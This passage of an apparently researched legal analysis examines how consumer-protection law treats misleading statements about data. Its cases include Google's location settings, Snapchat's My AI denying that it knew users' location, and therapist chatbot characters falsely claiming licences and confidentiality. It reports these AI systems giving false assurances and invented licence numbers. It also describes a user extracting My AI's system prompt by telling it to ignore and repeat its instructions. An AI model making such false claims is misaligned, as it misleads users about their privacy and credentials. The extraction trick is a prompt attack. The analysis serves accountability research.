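Alexa users also brought a class action, *Garner v. Amazon*, partly under Washington State's consumer protection law, and it got further than the government's case. According to Top Class Actions (2026), Judge Robert Lasnik acknowledged in March 2026 that Amazon's promises to delete data could mislead people, particularly if it kept transcripts after they asked for deletion, but he did not find the company liable under that law. He held that Amazon had clearly disclosed that it kept Alexa data and used it to improve its services, and he saw no evidence from which a reasonable jury could find that the plaintiffs were harmed. The users asked him in April to reinstate the claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2026). The FTC does not have to prove actual harm to show deception, so it may be able to challenge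 a false statement about deletion more easily than the people who relied on it can.

The FTC has continued to bring such cases under its current leadership. In March 2026 it filed a complaint and proposed settlement against the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. According to PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup*, the FTC alleged that OkCupid gave a facial recognition company almost three million user photos, along with users' location and demographic information. The recipient was Clarifai, an AI company in which an OkCupid founder had invested. Inside Privacy's *FTC alleges OkCupid data sharing amounted to a deceptive practice* reports that the FTC based its deception charge on the app's privacy policy, which did not disclose this sharing. The proposed order would bar the companies from misrepresenting how they handle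 personal data, including how they delete it. Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing* reports that the order does not include a fine.

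## Google's location settings: what a court said reasonable users understood

The US government settled its cases against Snapchat, Ruby and Amazon, so no judge had to decide whether ordinary users understood the companies' statements the way the government alleged. A similar question went to trial in Australia. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Google LLC and its Australian subsidiary in October 2019 over two account settings on Android phones. In April 2021 Justice Thawley of the Federal Court ruled that Google had misled some users about its collection of their location data, though he rejected parts of the ACCC's case.

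### Two settings that both affected location

Google's "Location History" setting was off by default. The other setting, "Web & App Activity", was on by default and let Google save a record of what people did on its services. In a later case, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (2022), Justice Yates explained that this record covered searches, activity in Google Maps and commands to Google Assistant, along with data such as the user's location.

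A user who switched off Location History could still have location data saved to their account, where Google could use it to tailor advertisements. To stop this, the user also had to find and turn off Web & App Activity, a setting whose name doesn't mention location. The Associated Press reported the problem in August 2018. Google had already changed some of its screens by then, and it had fixed the rest by 20 December.

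Under the Australian Consumer Law, as in the United States, the regulator does not have to show that a company meant to mislead anyone or actually misled a particular person. The ACCC sorted users by what they were doing when they saw Google's explanations. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 4)* (2022), the later ruling on penalties, restates what Justice Thawley found for each group.

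| What the user was doing | When | What Google implied to some users | Accounts that may have seen the screens | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a Google account on an Android phone and opening "More Options" | April to December 2018 | Location History was the setting that controlled whether Google obtained their location | 76,000 | A$10 million |
| Turning Location History back off after turning it on | January 2017 to October 2018 | Google would no longer obtain their location, or would use it only while they were using a Google service and not keep it | 57,000 | A$10 million |
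| Opening the Web & App Activity page to consider turning that setting off | March 2017 to November 2018 | Leaving the setting on would not let Google obtain, keep or use their location | 1.3 million | A$40 million |

All of these claims were implied. Google misled people on the Web & App Activity page by not mentioning location in its explanation of the setting. Someone who checked the page for information about location could reasonably conclude that the setting had nothing to do with it.

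Among people setting up an account, the finding covers those who opened no "Learn more" link or only the one for Location History. It excludes anyone who opened the link for Web & App Activity, presumably because Google gave the accurate explanation there.

### The reasonable user who stops reading

Google argued that the court should imagine a single reasonable user who has one reaction to each screen. On this view, if that person would have read on and found the right answer, Google would not have misled any of the users. According to *Google judgment* (Webb, Hayes and colleagues, 2021), Google also argued that because its screens referred prominently to its privacy policy, the court should treat a reasonable user as having read the policy carefully.

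Justice Thawley rejected both arguments. He accepted in Google's favour that users who read everything probably understood correctly, and that those who stopped early knew there was more to read, according to *Federal Court makes landmark decision on data transparency* by Downes, McMahon and colleagues. But he found that most people would have scanned the Privacy and Terms screen or read it fairly quickly, and would have been less inclined to look further with each extra link.

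The judge drew heavily on expert evidence from behavioural economics about how people make decisions when they have little time and the information is complicated, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Key learnings from ACCC v Google (No 2) for disclosing data practices*. He found that some users, including some who were especially concerned about privacy, would not have behaved in the "extremely careful and attentive way" that Google proposed. That seems realistic, since a person can care a lot about being tracked and still not read four linked pages about it.

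The judge also held that misleading some reasonable users was enough. In a passage that Lau and Thomas quote in *The ACCC continues its foray into data privacy in ACCC v Google* (2021), he wrote that one would not condone misleading conduct towards the public "just because 51% of consumers" would not be misled. It is less clear how small the misled group can be. Downes and colleagues refer to a "not insignificant number" of reasonable users, which is close to the FTC's "significant minority", while Webb and colleagues think misleading any reasonable person in the group might be enough. The difference would seldom matter for a plain false answer from an AI assistant, since nearly everyone would understand it the same way.

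The judge also thought that Australians who read that Google would "process" their data would not necessarily understand that the company would keep the data and use it later. An AI assistant that has learned its phrasing from privacy policies could easily use the same word.

### Where the regulator lost

The ACCC failed on two allegations. It claimed Google had led users to believe that the only way to stop it using their location in services such as Maps was to stop using those services. It also claimed users would have thought Google used their location only for their own benefit, for example to recommend trips, and not to target advertisements at other people. Both allegations seem to require users to draw fairly elaborate conclusions from the screens. Google paid half of the ACCC's costs for this stage of the case.

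The regulator lost its next case against Google entirely. In 2016 Google had asked account holders for permission to combine their personal information with their activity on other companies' websites and apps. The ACCC alleged that Google did not explain this change properly. In December 2022 Justice Yates dismissed the claim because he found that Google had explained the change on the first page of its notice.

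Justice Yates agreed with the earlier ruling that, if the first page had misled people, Google could not have relied on the chance that they would read a later page and realise their mistake. But he thought people who did not take the trouble to read the first page were not acting reasonably in their own interests.

He was also much less impressed by the behavioural economics evidence, which he found "of very limited assistance". The two sides' experts reasoned from general principles about how people would read the notice and reached conflicting conclusions. The regulator's expert had not tested her predictions, and neither side called any account holders as witnesses. A regulator challenging a vague or half-true reply from an assistant would probably need the kind of survey evidence that Sayyed calls for.

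### The A$60 million penalty

Google and the ACCC agreed on a penalty of A$60 million and asked the court to approve it. Justice Thawley could have refused, but he found the amount within an appropriate range. Under Australian law, such penalties are mainly meant to deter, so they have to be high enough that companies do not treat them as a cost of doing business.

The harm Google had done was hard to measure. The best estimate was that users of 1.3 million accounts may have seen one of the screens, but the parties agreed that nobody could establish how many of those users Google had misled. The penalty works out at about A$46 per account. Nor could anyone calculate what Google had gained. The judge considered the company's size, with Australian revenue of US$2.1 billion to US$3 billion a year, and the sensitivity of location data. He imposed the largest share of the penalty for the Web &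 App Activity page because far more people had seen it.

The ACCC did not allege that Google had broken the law deliberately, and both sides agreed that its senior managers were not involved. The judge still said it was unacceptable to expose consumers to being misled about such matters, "even by conduct which is not deliberate". A company whose assistant misinforms users by accident could therefore face a substantial penalty in Australia for a first violation, whereas the FTC generally could not obtain one under Section 5. Most of Google's conduct took place before September 2018, when the maximum penalty per violation rose from A$1.1 million to at least A$10 million, according to the ACCC's *Google LLC to pay $60 million for misleading representations*.

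The court also found Google Australia liable, even though it had not prepared the screens. Google Australia sold Pixel phones with the software installed, so it appeared to reasonable users that it had adopted its parent company's statements. It did not have to pay a separate penalty. The ACCC could try a similar argument against a deployer that puts another company's model into its own product.

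### The American cases

The Associated Press report also prompted an investigation by US state attorneys general. Forty of them settled with Google for $391.5 million in November 2022, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *40 Attorneys General Announce Historic Google Settlement over Location Tracking* (2022). They relied on state consumer protection laws and concluded that Google had misled people about the same two settings since at least 2014. Google agreed to show users more information whenever they turn a location-related setting on or off, and to make the key facts about tracking unavoidable.

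Texas sued separately under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, but a state appeals court dismissed the location claims. The state's petition to the Texas Supreme Court was pending when Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion, according to Mealey's *Texas Settles Google Privacy Suits For More Than $1.3 Billion* (2025). The settlement also covers claims about private browsing and biometric data (Bracewell, 2025), so it is hard to tell how much of the money was for location.

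The class action *Rodriguez v. Google* reached a jury in 2025, but under privacy law. It concerned an extension of the Web & App Activity setting that covered what people did in other companies' apps rather than their location. Google kept collecting this data in anonymised form after users switched the setting off. The jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy under the California Constitution and for intrusion upon seclusion, a common-law claim that requires highly offensive conduct. It awarded about $425.7 million, roughly $4 for each of the 98 million users. It rejected a third claim, under a state computer-access law, and did not find malice, oppression or fraud, according to MLex.

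Google's statements to users were still central to the verdict. Judge Richard Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in his *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026) that the violation "stemmed from Google's misrepresentations", since collecting the data was not unlawful in itself. Google had told users that they could control what it saved "in your Google Account". At trial, it argued that users should have realised it would keep using data outside the account, but the jury disagreed. The users' lawyers also had a survey commissioned by Google, in which participants expected the switch to stop their activity from being saved, and an email in which a Google employee called the wording "very deceptive".

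The judge refused to order Google to stop collecting the data or to hand over $2.36 billion in alleged profits. By then, Google had added a notice that it can collect data not associated with an account regardless of the settings, and he thought this fixed the main problem. Kemp (2021), in *‘World first’, Federal Court found Google misled users about personal location data*, wrote after the Australian ruling that a law against misleading people makes companies describe what they do with data but does not make them do less of it. Similarly, a company could fix its AI assistant's false "we don't keep this" by having the assistant admit that the company does.

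Judge Seeborg entered final judgment in March 2026 and declined in August to overturn the verdict. Google has appealed, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026).

### What carries over to an assistant's answer

Suppose a user with Web & App Activity on asks an assistant whether turning off Location History will stop Google saving where they go, and it wrongly answers "yes". The ACCC had to prove at trial that some people took that meaning from Google's screens. The assistant's answer would need little interpretation because it expressly makes the claim in response to the user's question. Google would also find it harder to argue that a careful user would have followed the links, since asking a direct question is a reasonable way to check.

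A narrower answer could mislead the same way the screens did. "Turning it off stops new entries in your Location History" might be true, but the user would probably conclude that Google was no longer saving their location anywhere. To avoid this, the assistant would have to mention Web & App Activity, which the user may never have heard of.

The Australian rulings also give some guidance on where a correction should go. A qualification in the same short reply would probably count, because a reasonable user would read it. A link to the privacy policy probably would not correct a false "yes". It is less clear whether a correction near the end of a very long reply would count.

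The comparison is weaker in other respects because Google's screens were fixed text, whereas an assistant writes each reply for one person. The court could consider how a range of reasonable people would read Google's screens, and the ACCC could estimate how many accounts had seen them. With an assistant, a court might pay more attention to what the user had asked and already knew, and to any warning that the assistant can make mistakes. The regulator would also need chat logs, or the results of asking the same question many times, to show how often the assistant gave the false answer.

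## Snapchat's My AI: an assistant that denied knowing users' location

In April 2023, Snapchat's assistant, My AI, told users that it did not know where they were, then told at least one of them where to find the nearest McDonald's. My AI ran on OpenAI's language models, so Snap, Snapchat's owner, was the deployer and OpenAI the developer. Apparently nobody had written the false statement about location, whereas somebody at Google wrote the screens that misled people about their location settings.

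### What users saw, and how Snap explained it

Snap launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and opened it to all users on 19 April. Two days later, Kahn and Robison (2023) reported in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* on David An, a software developer and mathematics student. Whenever An asked My AI if it knew his location, it replied "I do not have access to your location information" and added that it didn't know where he was. It then offered to help with local recommendations if he shared his location.

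Another user posted screenshots on Twitter in which My AI denied knowing the user's location and then said exactly where the nearest McDonald's was. More than a million people viewed the post. Kahn and Robison, writing for Fortune, got similar results when they tried it. They did not say how many times they tried, so their test shows that the false answer was easy to get but not how often ordinary users got it.

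A Snap spokesperson said that My AI might give location-based answers to users who had let Snapchat use their location, and called it an experimental chatbot that "can occasionally produce incorrect answers".

Snap gave a fuller account five days later in *An Explainer* (2023). It said that My AI collected no new location data. If a user had already given Snapchat permission, My AI could use Snapchat's data on where they were and what was nearby, for example to suggest Italian restaurants. Snap had also changed My AI to make clear when it had access to a user's location and when it didn't. The company did not explain why My AI had been denying that it had this access.

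Snap also disclosed that when users stop sharing their location with Snapchat, it "may take a little time" for the change to reach My AI. The Washington Times (2023) pointed out that Snap did not say how long. A user who has just turned off location sharing might well ask My AI whether it still knows where they are, to check that the setting worked. If My AI said no during the delay, the answer would be false, and the user would have no reason to check again.

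### Why My AI probably gave the false answer

An had also gotten My AI to print what looked like its system prompt by asking it to ignore its instructions and then repeat them. The prompt included the user's city, the local time, and an instruction not to mention the user's location unless it was "particularly relevant to the dialogue".

Text obtained this way is not fully reliable, because a model can invent a plausible prompt. But Snap later confirmed the main points to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), when a user writes to My AI, Snap sends OpenAI the message along with some of the user's earlier messages, whether the user is aged 13 to 17, Snap's own guidelines for the replies, and the user's city if they have allowed location access. The city seems to go with every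 message, even those unrelated to places. Snap gave the regulator this description in July 2023, so it may not match the April version in every detail.

If it does match, the denial was wrong even about the information the model was given. The city alone is not enough to find the nearest McDonald's, so Snapchat probably looked up nearby places separately for that answer, though Snap has not published the details.

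There are two likely reasons why a model that had the user's city would deny having it, and both may have played a part. OpenAI's models had presumably learned to answer questions about themselves in settings where nobody supplies a location and "I do not have access to your location" is correct. My AI may have repeated that answer despite the city in its prompt. It may also have treated Snap's instruction not to mention the location as an instruction to deny having it.

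Kahn and Robison wrote that Snap "seems to have instructed" My AI to tell users it had no access to their location, but the instruction they quote does not go that far. It permits an honest answer if read literally, because a question about the user's location surely makes the location relevant. Snap may have had an innocent reason for the instruction, since a chatbot that mentions your city unprompted is unsettling. Other parts of the prompt asked My AI to behave like a friend and to keep most answers to one or two sentences, which perhaps made a qualified answer such as "I know your city but not your address" less likely.

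Snap could have tested which explanation was right by removing the instruction and asking the same question a few hundred times. If the denials had continued, training would have been the more likely cause. Snap reported a fix within a week of the Fortune article, which suggests that changing the prompt was enough, because Snap is very unlikely to have had OpenAI's model retrained that quickly.

Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Fortune that My AI was not lying, because lying requires intent and chatbots have none. That would not help Snap under Section 5, which does not require intent. Snap's first assessment of My AI's data protection risks, written three days before the launch, used the example of someone asking for the best Mexican food in their town and getting suggestions based partly on their city. Snap therefore knew the correct answer to An's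 question from the start. It is unclear whether Snap knew that My AI was giving the wrong answer, though asking My AI the question a few times before launch would probably have revealed it.

### Was the denial a representation?

My AI's denial was true for users who had never let Snapchat use their location, so the FTC's test for deception matters for those who had allowed it.

The denial was an express claim, so the FTC would not need a survey to establish its basic meaning. Snap's best response is probably that the claim was narrower than it sounded. Snap says My AI works with a user's city or region rather than their precise position, and some people would understand "location information" to mean a point on a map. The "I" in the denial could also refer to the model alone, not to Snapchat.

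Neither argument seems very convincing. My AI added that it didn't know where An was, and naming a city is a good answer to the question of where someone is. Its offer to help if he shared his location also implied that he hadn't shared it yet. But anyone who had switched on location access for Snapchat had already shared it with My AI, whether or not they realised. Snap could still argue that a chatbot's words are not the company's own, but that is a separate question from what the words mean.

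### Would it mislead reasonable users?

Snap has a stronger argument on this point, because users had given Snapchat permission to use their location and so arguably knew that the app had it. But many of them would have done so long before My AI existed, perhaps to appear on a map that their friends could see. They could not tell from the permission whether Snapchat passed their location to the new chatbot, which is probably what someone who asked My AI about it wanted to know. The FTC charged Snapchat in 2014 despite a similar permission notice on Android.

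Snap also showed people a notice when they first used My AI. By its own account, Snap explained in the notice that My AI might use information they had shared with Snapchat to personalise its responses. This is a better defence than a privacy policy because users saw the notice in the app before they could ask anything. But as Snap describes it, the notice was general. A careful user might have wondered whether "information" included their location, asked My AI, and been told no. Most people would give more weight to a specific answer than to an earlier, general notice.

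The description of My AI was more specific, and Kahn and Robison acknowledge that it disclosed the chatbot's access to users' city-level location. Aitken thought that asking a chatbot questions was no substitute for reading an app's privacy statements, but that it was "very reasonable to expect" a chatbot to give accurate information about its own privacy settings. The legal test is closer to her second point because it depends on how reasonable people behave rather than how carefully they ought to read.

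That leaves the warning that My AI was experimental and made mistakes. In the spring of 2023 most people had little experience with chatbots, and some would have treated My AI as a toy and believed little of what it said. But users can't tell from a warning about occasional errors which answers are wrong, and My AI gave An the same wrong answer whenever he asked. The FTC addressed the legal effect of such warnings in its 2026 proposal on AI accuracy.

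The age of the users makes Snap's position worse. Between 1 March and 18 April 2023, when My AI was still limited to subscribers, about 35.5% of its daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17, according to the ICO. If the American figures were similar, the FTC might ask how an ordinary teenager would understand the denial. In its November 2023 risk assessment, Snap rated it "probable" that, without extra explanation, teenagers would not understand how My AI used their data or what the limits of chatbots were. Snap concluded that its explanations reduced the risk to "low", but it wrote that assessment seven months after the denials.

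### Was it material?

Snap could argue that the truth would not have changed what users did. The user had already allowed location access, and My AI had only the city, which it used to answer the user's questions. Someone looking for a McDonald's presumably does not mind the app having their city.

This argument is reasonable for some users, including those who asked mainly to test the chatbot, but others could have acted on a correct answer by switching off location access or being more careful about what they typed. In the November assessment, Snap itself listed the risk that someone could identify a user by combining their city with the contents of a conversation, which might expose the user to physical harm.

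Snap probably has the best evidence on materiality. If its records show that many people turned off location access after the screenshots spread, the denial mattered to them. If hardly anyone did, Snap could use that to rebut the presumption that an express claim is material, although some users may not have known how to change the setting. Based on public information, the FTC would have a fairly good case on all three elements, though materiality would perhaps be the hardest to prove.

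### What the regulators did

No regulator appears to have brought a case over the denial itself, although three of them took an interest in My AI.

The ICO opened its investigation in June 2023. That October it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed My AI's risks before launch and had failed to consider people's expectations about the use of their location data. The ICO proposed to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced an adequate assessment. Snap submitted a much more detailed one in November, and the ICO accepted it in May 2024. In its announcement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and said it would continue to monitor My AI.

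The ICO's decision covers only Snap's duties to assess risks and, where the risk is high, to consult the regulator. It makes no finding on the rest of Snap's data processing. The ICO checked whether Snap had described and assessed the processing properly, not whether My AI described it truthfully, so a company could pass this kind of review even if its assistant gave false answers.

The FTC came closer to a deception case, but it is impossible to tell how close because its complaint against Snap is not public. In January 2025 it announced that it had referred the complaint to the Justice Department. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) explains that the investigation grew out of a review of Snap's compliance with its 2014 order, and that the complaint concerns My AI and the "risks and harms to young users" that allegedly resulted. The statement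 does not mention location.

Three commissioners voted to publish the statement and two were absent. Ferguson, one of the absent commissioners, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the complaint misinterpreted Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of speech. He became the agency's chair a few days later. Swift (2025), in *Snap warns of continued regulatory risk from US 'My AI' chatbot probe*, reports that Snap has also disputed the complaint, saying it relies on inaccurate and unproven claims. According to Snap's *2025 Annual Report*, the Justice Department let the statutory deadline pass, which returned the complaint to the FTC. By the time of the report, the FTC had taken no further action, and Snap had no indication that it would.

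Utah is the only one of the three with a case in court. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), filed that June with the state's attorney general, accuses Snap of addicting children, exposing them to predators and misleading the public about safety. Part of it concerns My AI and location. When users switch on Snapchat's "Ghost Mode", the app tells them their friends can't see their location. Utah alleges that a reasonable user would assume Snap and My AI no longer have it either, when both do. Snap explains this on a support page, but Utah says users cannot reach the page through a link. Like the Australian case against Google, Utah's theory rests on what a setting implies.

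The public version of Utah's complaint, which has many redactions, does not mention the April 2023 denials in its section on My AI or in its list of violations. Perhaps Utah saw little point in pursuing something that Snap said it had corrected two years earlier.

But the complaint does challenge another of My AI's replies. My AI told a state investigator, who was using a test account for a 15-year-old, "I'm safe to use", and said that it respected the user's privacy and kept conversations secure. Utah presents this as Snap's assurance to its users and calls it false and misleading. Utah treats the chatbot's words as the company's without arguing why, much as the FTC did with Ashley Madison's automated messages. The court may never have to rule on the reply, because it is one of several assurances that Utah quotes and the list of violations does not include it separately.

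Another of Utah's screenshots shows a denial very similar to the one about location. When the test user asked whether My AI remembered how old they were, it answered "I don't have your age on file". But Snap had told the ICO that it sends OpenAI the user's age group with each message, and it told the US Senate that it had programmed My AI to take that group into account. The answer might be defensible if "age" means an exact number, but it would leave most users with the wrong impression. Utah used the exchange only to show that My AI kept chatting with someone who claimed to be 12. If My AI was still giving this answer in 2025, as the complaint implies, Snap may have corrected the chatbot's replies about location without checking its replies about other data.

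Internal messages might help Utah show that Snap knew My AI was unreliable. Senior engineering managers at Snap called the launch "reckless" because the company had not tested My AI enough, according to News From The States, which reported on details that Utah had originally redacted. The messages seem to be about My AI in general and do not show that anyone at Snap knew about its false answers on location.

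In a statement to KPCW (2025), Snap said it had "no higher priority" than its users' safety and had built privacy and safety features into the service from the start. It also sued in federal court to block Utah's case. Judge Jill Parrish dismissed that suit in March 2026 to avoid interfering with the state proceedings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). Utah can therefore continue in state court, where it seeks an injunction, repayment and civil penalties.

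### Bard, WhatsApp and Gemini

Other assistants have also given doubtful answers about data, and the errors do not always make the company look better. In March 2023, soon after Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public, the AI researcher Kate Crawford posted a screenshot in which Bard listed Gmail among the sources of its training data. Google replied that Bard was an early experiment that would make mistakes, and that it had not trained Bard on Gmail. If Google was right, Bard's answer falsely implied that the company had used private emails. Such a claim could drive people away from Gmail, but it would not lead them to share more than they intended, so a regulator would probably see little reason to pursue it.

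In June 2025, the Guardian reported that a man had asked Meta's assistant in WhatsApp for a train company's helpline and received a stranger's mobile number. When he asked where the number came from, the assistant gave conflicting explanations, including that it had made the number up and that it had taken it from a database. Meta pointed out that the number was on a public website and began with the same digits as the helpline, and said it did not train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp.

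My AI apparently had the user's city in its prompt and could have given the right answer. The WhatsApp assistant probably had no record of how it had produced the number, so its explanations were guesses, and the only accurate reply would have been "I don't know." Giving it Meta's privacy rules would not have helped much, because the man was asking about one particular number.

In 2026, Google's Gemini reportedly told a user that it had saved their medical details. If it hadn't, it falsely reported a completed action, like an assistant that claims to have deleted a file when it hasn't. A false claim of saving poses less privacy risk than a false claim of deletion, because the company holds less data than the user thinks. But a user who trusts the claim may not keep another copy of medical information they expect to need.

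## Therapist characters that promised confidentiality

Snap designed My AI's character itself, but Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio let users create characters and publish them for anyone to chat with. Many of the popular ones are therapists. In June 2025, 22 consumer, privacy, labour and other groups asked the FTC and the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state to investigate both companies over these characters. In their complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), the groups objected that the characters claimed professional licences they did not have and promised users confidentiality when the companies' own terms ruled it out.

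### What the characters promised

The groups tested the most popular therapy character on each platform. Character.AI's, called "Therapist", had 46 million interactions with users, and its tagline described it as a licensed CBT therapist (CBT is a common talking therapy). When a tester asked whether they could share private information and "be assured of confidentiality", the character replied, "Anything you share with me is confidential", with an exception for subpoenas and other legal demands.

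On Meta's platform, a character called "Therapyy" went further, telling the tester that their conversation was "Completely confidential", that it would never share anything they discussed, even with family, and that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected the conversation. HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them, and a chatbot on Instagram does not become a healthcare provider by calling itself a therapist.

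The companies had given themselves much more freedom to use people's data. By the groups' account, Character.AI's privacy policy let it use chats to train models, create new products and market its services. Its terms gave it a perpetual, irrevocable licence over conversations between users and characters. Meta's policies let it use the information it collected for advertising and product development, and share it with third parties.

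The groups published only a few conversations, so it is hard to say how often the characters made such promises. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports that staff for four US senators replicated many of a journalist's findings about fake therapists on Meta's platform. This suggests that the false licence claims, at least, were easy to reproduce.

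The groups also did not show that either company had misused a particular chat. But a therapist who promises confidentiality is claiming a duty to keep what the patient says private. If the company is free to use the chat for marketing, that claim is false even if the company never does so.

### How a persona and a model produce the promise

A character's creator writes very little of what it later tells users. Character.AI asked creators for a name, tagline, description, greeting, voice and search tags. Meta asked what the character does and what makes it unique, allowed up to 1,000 characters for the answer, and then generated a name and tagline. Creators could add a welcome message and more detailed instructions in the advanced settings. None of the fields the groups listed concerned privacy.

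The company's model writes the replies, continuing the conversation as the creator's character plausibly would. Real therapists tell new patients that their sessions are confidential, with a few legal exceptions, so a therapist character asked about confidentiality will most likely say the same. The Character.AI reply made an exception for subpoenas, which fits this explanation well.

A creator can therefore make a character promise confidentiality just by typing "licensed therapist", without thinking about privacy. The promise is usually true when a real therapist makes it, but the model has carried it over to a product where it is false. My AI's denial that it had users' locations may have come about in a similar way. Giving the model the privacy policy might not be enough to prevent this, because a therapist character would have to break character to explain that the company may use the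 session for marketing.

The groups also checked whether a creator could prevent the false claims. They made a Character.AI character called "Trauma therapist" and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. A tester told the character they were glad it was a licensed therapist and asked for its licence numbers. The character replied that it was licensed in North Carolina and working on a licence in Florida. It gave the number 5255 and named a state social work board as the issuer. The groups searched the board's register and found nobody with that number.

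The test used a leading question in a single conversation, and the model might have answered a neutral question correctly. But people looking for help may well ask just as hopefully. The test also weakens the argument that the false claims are statements by the users who create the characters. The groups argue that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, should not cover text that the company's own model wrote.

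For contrast, the groups included a transcript in which ChatGPT did not claim to be licensed or promise confidentiality. This suggests that the therapist persona matters, though ChatGPT also runs on a different model. A better test would be to ask Character.AI's model the same question with and without the persona.

Companies can override a persona. 404 Media reported that Meta had started making its characters answer questions about being a "licensed therapist" with a script saying they were not licensed. Even characters unrelated to therapy gave the script when a user mentioned the phrase, so Meta was probably matching keywords. A user who asked only about confidentiality presumably would not have triggered it.

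### What three states allege

Texas, Kentucky and Pennsylvania have each taken action involving Character.AI, and Texas's investigation also covers Meta. Only Texas has specifically challenged the claims of confidentiality.

| State | What the characters allegedly told users | What the company allegedly did | Type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, August 2025 | That they were licensed professionals and that chats were confidential | Logged chats and used them for targeted advertising and developing algorithms; marketed itself misleadingly as a mental health tool | Investigation |
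| Kentucky, January 2026 | That they were real, despite disclaimers | Concealed how it used chats, including children's; misrepresented the product's safety | Lawsuit |
| Pennsylvania, May 2026 | That one of them was a psychiatrist licensed in the state | Practised medicine without a licence through its AI system | Lawsuit |

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sent the companies civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to provide information. He had been investigating Character.AI since December 2024 over its handling of children's data, according to PPC Land. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025), makes the same comparison as the consumer groups, that the chatbots "assert confidentiality" while the terms of service reveal that the companies log and exploit the chats. He was investigating possible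 violations of several consumer protection laws, including those against "privacy misrepresentations". The announcement does not specify whether the misrepresentation would be the chatbot's promise or a statement by the company itself.

Kentucky's claims about data concern what the company allegedly failed to disclose. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI reused chats to improve its model without users' consent and concealed its use of children's data for this purpose. The consumer groups' complaint, however, describes both companies' policies as "crystal clear" that they can use chats for product development. Both complaints could be right, for example if Character.AI began using older chats in a new way, or if a policy that children won't read is not adequate disclosure. But if a regulator brought both claims, a clearer policy would make it easier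 to prove that the character's promise was false and harder to prove that the company hid anything.

Kentucky's approach to the characters' statements may be more useful. It alleges that the company never told consumers that its chatbots would "deceptively assure users" that they were real. On this theory, the company deceived consumers by not warning them what its characters would say, so the state can avoid arguing that a character's words are the company's. A regulator could similarly allege that a company failed to warn users that its therapist characters would falsely promise confidentiality.

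The company's knowledge would probably matter more under this theory. It would also affect the amount at stake, because Kentucky can seek up to $2,000 for each willful violation. The state points out that in December 2024 Character.AI decided to strengthen its disclaimers rather than ban characters with titles such as "therapist" and "doctor". This suggests that the company knew people might rely on these characters, though not necessarily that it knew they promised confidentiality. Character.AI responded that it was reviewing the allegations and was disappointed that the state had sued instead of continuing to talk, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*.

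Pennsylvania attributes a character's words directly to the company. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) says that an investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression, and when he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave him an invalid licence number.

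Pennsylvania sued under its Medical Practice Act, which bars unlicensed people from presenting themselves as doctors. The state does not have to prove injury, and it asks only for an order to stop. It makes no claim about data or confidentiality. If Pennsylvania wins, other regulators could cite the case as a sign that courts will hold a company responsible for a character's claims, although a court might read a consumer protection law differently.

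Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law lets states continue enforcing laws of this kind, at least until they try to collect money. In November 2026 Kentucky and Pennsylvania joined a group of states objecting to the sale of Character.AI's user data. Giella (2026), *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, does not include Texas in that group. Neither lawsuit directly asks a court whether a character's false promise of confidentiality is deceptive, so both states could win without settling that question.

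### The defence that the characters are fiction

Character.AI's main defence is that nobody should take its characters literally. After Pennsylvania sued, a spokesperson told NPR that the characters are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-play. According to Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), the spokesperson pointed to disclaimers in every chat telling users that no real person is behind a character and that they should treat what it says as fiction. The company also warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

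This is a good defence for much of what happens on the platform. A pirate character that claims to have buried treasure deceives nobody. Some people who chat with a therapist character are also role-playing, and their question about confidentiality and the character's reassuring answer may both be part of the fiction. Character.AI's disclaimer covers everything a character says, so it is also broader than Snap's warning that My AI could make mistakes.

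A disclaimer that the character is not a real person works much less well when a user sincerely asks about privacy. The company has a real copy of what the user told the invented therapist. Someone can fully accept that there is no human therapist and still want to know who else will see the chat, and the disclaimer doesn't cover that. It might even make the promise of confidentiality more believable, because the user may feel that nobody is there to repeat the secret.

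A court would have to decide how reasonable users understood the exchange. The tester on Character.AI asked about sharing private information before revealing anything, which looks more like deciding what to disclose than role-playing. Under the FTC's test, a claim can be deceptive if it would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Although some users would ask the same question as part of a game, many people who search for a trauma therapist are probably in real distress.

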